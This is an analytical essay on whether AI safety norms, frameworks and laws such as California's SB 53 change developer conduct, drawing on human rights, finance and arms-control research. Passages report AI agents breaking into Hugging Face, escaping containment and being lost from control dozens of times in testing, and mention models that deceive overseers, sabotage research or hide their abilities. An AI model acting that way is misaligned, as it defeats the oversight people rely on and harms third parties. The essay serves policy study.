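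The similarities could have arisen without copying, because Chinese engineers build the same kinds of agents and see the same failures. Persuasion may also have played a part, since senior Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on red lines in Beijing the year before the 2025 framework appeared. Either way, Chinese institutions want the result to be their own. In the first issue of the Fudan journal, the university's president, Jin Li, aims to advance "a Chinese approach to AI governance". Acharya's theory suggests that China is more likely to require testing under its own framework than to sign a text drafted in Oslo or Paris.

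### Peer pressure among developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members exchange ideas about safety frameworks, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Singhal finds that the leading frameworks cover much the same dangers: misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and models that resist oversight or pursue goals of their own. The companies may have copied one another, but they also consult many of the same experts and expect to face the same regulators.

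Staff who change employers take ideas with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it published the first safety framework two years later. The idea came largely from the evaluation group now called METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future models, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. Governments hired from the same small group of researchers. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, became head of safety at the American AI safety institute, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, led research at the British one.

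In such a small profession, a researcher can easily learn that a former colleague's company runs a test their own company skips, and ask a manager why. But managers also compare their companies with rivals, which can give them a reason to relax safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if even one other developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Anthropic's policy now lists safeguards it promises to apply itself and others it recommends for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that models with a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

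## Does adoption on paper change what governments and companies do?

A government that signs a text mainly to keep up with its peers has little reason to spend money on carrying it out. Sociologists call the gap between formally adopting a norm and following it decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, using schools and hospitals that adopted the rules and job titles people expected but left daily work much the same. Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to measure this gap for human rights treaties, and a few have begun to measure it at AI companies.

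### Why signatories look better than they are

Actors who already behave well are likelier to sign, a problem that statisticians call selection. Suppose a government invites 100 companies to sign a pledge to report AI incidents. Forty of them already report 90 per cent of their incidents, and the other sixty report 30 per cent. Thirty of the careful companies sign, along with ten of the careless ones, and nobody changes anything. The average reporting rates are then:

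Signatories: (30 × 90 + 10 × 30) ÷ 40 = 75 per cent

Others: (10 × 90 + 50 × 30) ÷ 60 = 40 per cent

The signatories do 35 points better although the pledge had no effect. More generally:

gap between signatories and others = effect of signing + gap that would have existed anyway

An outsider can observe only what governments and companies do after they sign. To find the effect of signing, a researcher has to estimate what they would have done without it.

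Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article restricted these payments much less often than others. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that most of the difference came from which governments signed, since the Fund discouraged them from accepting until they were ready. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found that signing had an effect.

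Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely than other dictatorships both to torture people and to join the UN Convention against Torture. He suggested that the opposition in these countries had enough freedom to demand concessions from the government, such as joining the convention, and to do things that got its members arrested. A researcher who compared members with non-members could wrongly conclude that joining the convention leads to torture.

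### The argument over human rights treaties

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Yale law professor Oona Hathaway examined whether countries that had ratified a human rights treaty behaved better than she would expect from their wealth, their type of government and whether they were at war. Her data covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics in 166 countries over about forty years. Countries that had ratified a treaty often seemed to behave worse than expected. Hathaway suggested that joining a treaty lets a government express a position, and that where nobody checks whether it complies, the praise it receives can reduce the pressure to change.

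Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) studied whether ratifying human rights treaties reduced killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment by the state, which they scored on a five-point scale for about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999. Governments that had ratified more treaties did not repress their people less, and some repressed them more. But repression was lower in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations, such as campaign groups. They called this a "paradox of empty promises" and concluded that treaties help indirectly, by lending legitimacy to people who make demands of their governments. Selection affects this finding too, since a government that lets its citizens join such groups is probably less repressive to begin with.

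Simmons returned with a different design in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She looked for things that influence whether a country ratifies but should not influence how its police behave, such as how difficult its constitution makes ratification. If countries that ratified partly for such reasons still improved, selection is a less likely explanation. (The method is only as good as the assumption that constitutional procedure has no other connection with police conduct.)

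Simmons found that the torture convention made little difference in stable democracies, which already mostly respected the right, or in stable dictatorships, where nobody could safely use it. It helped in countries between the two, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success. She describes treaties putting an issue on the legislature's agenda, giving lawyers an argument in court, and encouraging people to organise. In one of her cases, Israel ratified the convention in 1991, and campaigners petitioned the Supreme Court repeatedly until it ruled in 1999 that the security service had no authority to use physical methods in interrogation.

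Simmons also distinguishes governments that ratify sincerely from those that ratify for show, and both from "false negatives", which agree with a norm but do not ratify because of domestic politics or law. The United States may be a false negative on AI testing, since it has kept testing frontier models without joining either of the 2026 declarations.

All these studies depend on records of how much abuse occurred. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that the record-keepers had become stricter. Most scales of abuse come from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Over the decades, their staff looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse, so a country that behaved identically in 1980 and 2005 could get a worse score in 2005.

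Fariss combined thirteen data sets to correct for this. He assumed that records of mass killings, which historians keep revising as evidence emerges, reflect the same standard in every year, and he allowed the standard behind the annual reports to change. In his estimates, human rights improved over time instead of stagnating, and countries that had ratified the torture convention did better than others, which reversed the earlier result. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected in 2018 that the improvement depends on the mass-killing data. A decline in mass killings is a gain, but it does not show that police torture fewer prisoners.

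AI regulators will soon have the same difficulty. California's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027. If the 2028 summary covers more incidents, the cause could be more dangerous models, better monitoring or more honest reporting by companies.

### 7,400 emails asking for an anonymous company

Jason Sharman had already doubted that the worldwide spread of laws against money laundering did much to reduce crime. *Global Shell Games* (2014), which he wrote with Michael Findley and Daniel Nielson, reports what happened when the three, instead of using official records, posed as customers and asked firms to break the rules.

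Criminals use shell companies, which do no real business, because the police cannot trace money past a company whose owner is unknown. The Financial Action Task Force, whose blacklist worries banks, therefore wants authorities to be able to identify the real owner of any company. This means that a firm that sets up companies for clients should ask for certified identity documents, such as a notarised copy of a passport.

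The team sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries. Each came from an invented consultant who wanted to set up a company and keep the owners' names private. In the ordinary version, the consultant lived in a small, rich, low-risk country. The team randomly chose which firms got a different version, so any difference in the replies came from the email and not from the kind of firm.

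| Change to the email | Effect on the firms |
|---|---|
| Mentions the international rules, sometimes with the penalties | No more likely to ask for documents |
| Offers to pay extra to avoid the paperwork | Much less likely to ask for certified documents |
| Customer works in government procurement in a corrupt country | Fewer replied, and those who did were less likely to ask for certified documents |
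| Customer has possible links to terrorism | Fewer replied, and fewer offered an anonymous company |

Nearly every government had endorsed the standards by then, but in 48 per cent of the replies the sender did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent the sender did not ask for any.

Firms in tax havens followed the international rules on checking who owned the companies they sold more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in poorer countries also followed them more often than those in rich ones. Foreign governments had pressed the havens for years, while the richest countries had mostly applied the pressure. Despite the international promise, no American statute required many American firms to check who owned the companies they sold.

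The experiment could not show whether a firm that never answered had refused or just ignored an odd email, or whether a firm that asked for nothing at first would have wanted a passport before it took payment. But it did show what firms did when they believed a real customer was asking, which legal assessors rarely see. Researchers could try the same thing on cloud companies by asking to rent a very large computing cluster under a suspicious identity.

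### The White House commitments, scored

No one has run an experiment of that kind on frontier developers, so the evidence about them comes mostly from what they publish. The most careful attempt to score that evidence is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies signed eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, information sharing and security. The paper splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point on a question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

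The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, the last to sign, did worst, with four. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent. Only the lower is possible, because the other five companies could have scored at most two-thirds each, which caps the average at about 21 per cent.

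High scores did not always mean much. Companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, but several earned full credit because they had no models that generate either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be selection, as in the made-up pledge above. They had no scores from before the signing and no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' conduct.

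A low score is ambiguous too, because a company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how. The scorers also had to interpret some very vague promises. Two of them scored every question separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them.

### Frameworks and report cards

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Twenty companies made that promise, and METR counted twelve published frameworks in the 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. About 60 per cent of the companies had therefore met the most basic requirement, which was to publish a framework.

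Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) then graded the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent, well short of what such industries expect. The scores don't measure whether companies follow their frameworks, so a low-scoring company might be more careful in practice than a high-scoring one.

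The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade AI companies. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the experts used public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from its most advanced systems. The index covers more than a count of documents does, but the experts still depend on what companies choose to reveal, so a company that admits a problem may get a lower grade than one that keeps it secret.

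Companies can also revise the document outsiders use to judge them. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure unannounced changes to developers' safety frameworks.

### The first year of SB 53

California's law gave these documents legal force in January 2026, and the first accusation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages research, and the Midas Project could find no sign of them.

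OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had only proxy tests for such independence, not a definitive one. Encode, one of the law's sponsors, disagreed that the text was ambiguous.

The dispute shows that a law of this type leaves the company to write the rule, interpret it and measure whether it applies. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Nolan reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

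California's incident-reporting duty failed its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get past other people's security and reach confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

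OpenAI's request for more regulation from California could be read as decoupling in reverse, with practice running ahead of the law. A less flattering reading is that OpenAI wants rules that would be harder on its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company on the "great cost and delays" of its new safeguards and reports an expert's view that smaller rivals might struggle to afford them.

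The attorney general, Rob Bonta, meanwhile opened a formal investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the same unfair competition and nuisance laws that Public Citizen and its allies had invoked four days earlier. SB 53 may still play a part in the case through the unfair competition law.

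The state's lawyers explicitly allege decoupling. They say OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, then failed to follow its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, they say, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. They also say OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. But if the figure is right, outsiders learned it from an investigator with a subpoena, and none of the scorecards would have revealed it.

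The Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, came out six days before the lawsuit. It is the most thorough assessment of the law so far, but it does not measure compliance. The guide treats the law as a way to produce evidence for future policies. It advises the state on which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It concludes that California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. One of the guide's advisers has since joined OpenAI.

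Other researchers are less worried about false reports. Large developers must report confidentially to the state on the risks of models they use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate those risks if no outsider can check, but considers the temptation weak because the reports leave a written record that could embarrass the company later. That record is a deterrent only if the truth comes out. The law also excuses false or misleading statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the late amendments.

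### What goes with real change

Some features of a norm seem to make decoupling less likely, but the evidence for them comes from different fields and is usually limited.

Human rights research provides good support for outside verification. *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, covers sixteen countries over thirty years. Safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as telling the family and giving the detainee access to a lawyer, reduced torture most. Prosecutions of torturers and unannounced visits by independent monitors also helped, but offices that only received complaints had no measurable effect. The study also found that passing a law reduced torture much less than following it.

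Who pays the verifier matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For half of the 473 plants in an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system kept reporting readings just below the legal limit, whatever the true figure. Those under the new one reported more honestly, and their factories cut pollution. The Illinois audit rule leaves each AI developer to hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system.

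California has taken smaller steps. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that lets the state accredit AI auditors and another that requires auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September asked officials for recommendations by 16 November on compulsory verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown.

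Human rights research, mainly Simmons's, gives the strongest support to the idea that commitments change behavior when domestic groups have the right to act on them. AI laws give such groups few legal tools. The Midas Project could read OpenAI's framework and complain, but the attorney general decides whether to seek penalties. Company staff know far more than any campaign group, but SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors.

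Penalties have a mixed record. Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) found that trade agreements were associated with less repression when they let a partner withdraw benefits over abuses, but not when their wording was softer. In finance, the threat of a blacklist led governments to pass laws, and the tax havens that foreign governments had pressed hardest did better in the shell-company experiment. But mentioning penalties in emails to firms had no effect, presumably because the firms did not expect anyone to impose them. A frontier developer could easily afford SB 53's fines even if it expected to be fined.

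A regulator also needs people who can understand the evidence. Wade Cole (2015), in *Mind the Gap*, found that human rights treaties did more good in states with capable civil services. The shell-company results suggest that capable staff are not enough, since the United States and Britain had plenty of capable officials and did little about anonymous companies. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that the state's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

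| Feature | Human rights evidence | Financial evidence | AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Supported, for independent visits to prisons and police cells | Supported for changes in law, unclear for practice | Suggestive, since the victim found the 2026 break-in before the developer did |
| Domestic groups with rights to act | Strongest support, mainly in partly democratic countries | Hardly studied | Untested, because the laws give them few rights |
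| Penalties | Supported, for prosecutions and trade benefits | Supported where the threat was credible | Too early to tell |
| Regulator capacity | Supported | Mixed, because rich countries did worse | Suggestive, from the use of subpoenas |

There is little evidence on AI, partly because the laws are so new. It would accumulate faster if the state published which frameworks it had checked and what it found. Without that information, outsiders can't tell a company that passed an inspection from one that was never inspected.

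## What stops or reverses the spread of a norm?

A company that quietly ignores its own safety framework still has to pretend to follow it, so the norm formally survives. Norms are in more danger when governments or companies openly argue against them, withdraw from a treaty or rewrite their promises. Scholars were slow to study such reversals, partly because Finnemore and Sikkink's model of a norm's life cycle ends when people take the norm for granted.

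### Campaigns against a norm

Opponents of a norm can build international networks too. In *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), the political scientist Clifford Bob describes how this happened in the fight over guns. When campaigners began pressing the UN in the 1990s to restrict small arms, gun groups from several countries, including the American National Rifle Association (NRA), formed a federation and lobbied at the same meetings. In 2005 Brazil held a referendum on banning the sale of guns to civilians. Early polls showed a large majority for the ban, but its opponents, who had taken advice from the NRA, told voters they were about to lose a right. About 64 per cent voted against the ban.

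Nobody has organised a comparable international network against testing AI models. Even the business groups that fought California's SB 53 did not object to the idea of a safety framework. Opposition to particular rules can still weaken a norm, because a duty to publish a framework has little effect if nobody can enforce it.

### Does the rule apply, or is the rule wrong?

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann's *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) separates two kinds of dispute about a norm. People can disagree about how it applies, for instance whether it covers a particular case, or they can deny its validity, rejecting the norm itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect disputes about application to do little harm and sometimes to strengthen a norm, since both sides have to spell out what it requires. Widespread disputes about validity weaken it.

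Japan first disputed how the international ban on commercial whaling applied, and later rejected the ban itself. For about thirty years it hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research, so it still accepted that it had to justify the hunting. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial hunting.

Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) uses the American debate over torture to show how a norm's life cycle can reverse. The ban on torture was about as well established as a norm can be, but after September 2001 officials in the Bush administration began to revise it, at first in secret. An August 2002 Justice Department memo defined torture so narrowly that the pain had to match that of organ failure or death. The argument became public after journalists obtained the memo in 2004. In 2006 Vice-President Dick Cheney agreed with a radio host that dunking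 a terrorist in water to save lives was a "no-brainer", and in 2008 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have confined the CIA to the army's interrogation methods. McKeown feared that other governments would follow, and that a reverse cascade could end the norm.

The norm has lasted better than he feared. President Obama banned the methods in 2009, and in 2015 Congress put the army's limits on interrogation into law. But the memo doesn't fit neatly into Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between disputing whether a norm is right and disputing how it applies. The memo accepted that torture was wrong and disputed only what counted as torture, yet it defined torture so narrowly that the ban covered almost nothing. An AI developer that writes its own danger thresholds could similarly set them so high that they restrict almost nothing, without criticising the idea of a threshold.

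### Five states leave the landmine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers created without the United States, Russia or China, lost its first members in the winter of 2025–26. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also intended to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities (the Finnish vote was 157 to 18). Withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the UN. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

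Ukraine, which Russia had mined heavily, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war stays bound until the war ends.

Norway borders Russia, as Finland does, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty and publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave. This casts doubt on the idea that countries abandon a weapons norm simply because a neighbour that never accepted it becomes dangerous. Norway had hosted the treaty's final negotiations in 1997, whereas Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, after most of Europe. Peer pressure may explain more of their membership than of Norway's, and governments that join a norm alongside others can leave the same way. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their position on withdrawal jointly, so none of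 the four had to go first.

The treaty's strictness probably mattered too. It bans mines in all circumstances and allows no reservations, so a government that wanted an exception for its eastern border had to leave the treaty. A looser text might have kept all five as members, but every other government could then have claimed the same exceptions.

The five are about 3 per cent of the membership. Their ministers promised to keep following the laws of war and to protect civilians, so they accept the reason for the ban but deny that it should bind a country facing Russia.

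### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release a more dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic then dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would help nobody while rivals pressed ahead. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

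Anthropic disputed that the duty to wait binds a developer acting alone, but not that dangerous models need safeguards. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is a dispute about the norm's application. But no developer will wait if they all take that view.

Around the same time, Anthropic kept the limits in its contract with the Department of War at the risk of losing the business. It may have kept those limits but given up its commitment to pause because losing a contract costs money, while pausing lets competitors build a better model.

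### The race argument

A developer or state that follows a costly rule alone falls behind those that do not, so the norm fails unless its rivals comply as well. A small model shows what this argument assumes. Developers A and B each either comply with a safety rule or race ahead. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 2, and the other loses 4 by falling behind. Each developer that races also makes an accident more likely, and the accident would hurt both of them. Call that expected cost 1 to each. In every cell of the table, A's result comes first:

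| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

A does better by racing whether B complies (1 instead of 0) or races (−2 instead of −5). B faces the same choice, so both race and get −2, although each would get 0 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the accident cost. Here it is again with the same values for leading and falling behind:

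| Accident cost that each racer adds for both | A's best choice if B complies | A's best choice if B races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race (1 against 0) | Race (−2 against −5) |
| 3 | Comply (0 against −1) | Race (−6 against −7) |
| 5 | Comply (0 against −3) | Comply (−9 against −10) |

If racing lowers a developer's payoff by 3, each developer does best by matching the other, so the problem is whether they trust each other. If it lowers the payoff by 5, a developer does better by not racing, even when its rival races.

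We cannot tell from public statements which row the industry is in. When Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, they were saying they would prefer everyone to slow down, which is true in all three rows. We would learn more from seeing whether a company slowed down once it had good evidence that the others had. The subscribers' antitrust suit makes such evidence harder to exchange.

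Verification is the most common reply to the race argument, and it solves the problem in the middle row. If inspectors can confirm that B is complying, A has enough reason to comply too. Inspection is not enough in the top row, because A would race even if it knew that B was complying. A government would also have to impose a penalty, worth more than 1 to deter a developer that expects its rival to comply and more than 3 to deter one that expects its rival to race. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is surely far below the value of a lead in frontier AI.

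Rivals can also punish each other if they expect to compete for a long time. A developer that breaks the agreement in the top row gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, once its rival stops complying too. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if each round matters at least a third as much as the one before it. A developer that expects the first company with self-improving AI to win for good sees no later rounds, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. Whether that company would win for good may be the most important disagreement behind the race argument, and it is about technology more than about norms.

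Mutual fear of accidents can make rivals more willing to restrain themselves. The break-ins of summer 2026 should have had this effect, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training that September without waiting for its rivals. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI was fixing a fault in its own containment.

Fear of an accident also has to be widely shared for the norm to hold. If developer A rates the harm from an accident at 3 and developer B rates it at 1, B will race whatever A does, and A's best response is to race too. One confident developer is enough to break an agreement among several worried ones, which is a strong argument for a law that covers every developer.

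Other rules burden companies so little that the race hardly affects whether they comply. Reporting incidents takes some staff time, and a 30-day government review delays sales while the developer keeps working on its next model. In the model, a short delay makes both the lead and the loss small, so even a modest accident cost makes complying worthwhile. The race is therefore a strong argument against a long pause but a weak one against most of the duties in the Call for Control, and companies that use it against reporting rules deserve some scepticism.

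### The fight over state laws

Only a government can bind a developer that wants to race, and in the United States the states acted first. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override the states' laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to one. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, notes that the ban would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Members who objected sent congressional leaders a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), and Congress left the ban out.

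Later proposals offered more in exchange:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ban in the House budget bill | Suspends most of them for ten years | Hardly any |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Overrides laws on developing models for three years | Safety frameworks and outside audits |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | A narrower override | Similar, with stronger audits |
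| September 2026 | Senate draft, unpublished | Overrides state AI laws | Duty to prevent catastrophes, with a power to block models |
| November 2026 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | States may go further | Frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers |

The June draft drew the most opposition. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted only state laws on developing models, not laws on using them. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the bill did not distinguish federalizing a law from overriding it. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a minimum that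 states could add to into a limit they could not exceed.

On 16 June more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to drop the override of state AI laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. The nearly even party split suggests that many signed to protect their own powers. A norm can therefore gain defenders who have no strong views on it.

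Trahan and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, revised the plan and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, had worried about the June draft but welcomed the narrower override in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less enthusiastic, objecting in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

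Senators were still considering the override in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would combine it with federal power to stop a release. Companies could challenge such a decision in court. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

The planned SAFE AI Act would drop the override of state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. But in November the sponsors published only an outline and were still asking for comments on the text. The FRONTIER Act is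 already before Congress, so the override is less likely but could still become law.

The legislators' letter was probably one of several causes between June and November, along with the break-ins by AI agents and an election that gave Democrats both houses from January. An override could also spread the norm if the federal law were as strict as Illinois's, because it would extend annual audits to developers in every state, even if it barred the states from adding requirements. Campaigners fear a weak federal law that states could not strengthen, which would freeze the norm at its current level.

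### Washington's word for it

The Trump administration also moved away from AI safety, then partly reversed course. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Five months later, his officials removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing institute. In June 2026, he signed the order that invites companies to submit unreleased models for review.

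Liu describes that order as the first federal review framework for frontier models, and reports that people working in policy immediately asked Congress to write it into law and make it compulsory. Some in the industry thought it was a sensible first attempt, while critics called it toothless. Compared with the Biden order, it gives officials earlier access to models but removes the obligation.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

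Testing survived for security reasons, although the administration had attacked safety rules as a burden on American companies in what looks like a dispute about validity. Campaigners who insisted on the word "safety" would have missed this. They would still have reason to worry about what officials choose to test, because a review aimed at cyberattacks may pay little attention to whether a model hides its abilities from its overseers.

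### Getting used to small breaches

A norm can also decay while everyone involved believes they are following it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the space shuttle programme and called it the normalization of deviance. On several flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they treated a little more erosion as acceptable. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

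Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, find four conditions behind such drift and illustrate them with *Challenger*, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The first is pressure to produce. NASA's launches were running late, and by 1986 engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

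Past success reassured people more than it should have. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth. Even if every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96^24, or about 38 per cent. Those flights therefore could not show that the shuttle was safe. Similarly, a few years of releasing AI models without a catastrophe cannot show that the models are safe, especially as each is more capable than the last.

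At Three Mile Island, information failed to reach the people who needed it. Operators had grown used to fixing small faults without reporting them, and when a valve stuck open, confusing instruments misled them about the reactor's condition. At Boeing, outside oversight had weakened. Company employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled their own engineers' objections.

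Barkett and colleagues think all four conditions now exist at frontier developers, which define, run and enforce their own safety policies. They recommend safety teams that production managers cannot overrule, written answers to staff objections and investigators as independent as those who examine plane crashes.

The analogy has limits. The paper uses three disasters chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and it acknowledges that these cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. The 2026 break-ins also led to published investigations and to OpenAI's pause, so developers have not treated every breach as routine. Smaller breaches are more worrying because a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times in testing, as California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI did, without having to explain most of those cases to an outsider. The shuttle's seals came to seem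 safe in roughly the same way.

### Can there be too many declarations?

Signing more texts could also make each one count for less. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, compares declarations to money, which loses value when a central bank prints more of it without any rise in output. If governments keep announcing historic cooperation on AI without building any means of enforcement, he argues, companies and officials learn to ignore the announcements. People at risk may also believe they are protected and stop demanding laws.

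Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, does not object to all soft law. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which leads step by step to binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. Decades of non-binding privacy guidelines came before the GDPR, for example. He suggests four signs that a text is iterative:

- It has a review mechanism or an expiry date.
- Its authors present it as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
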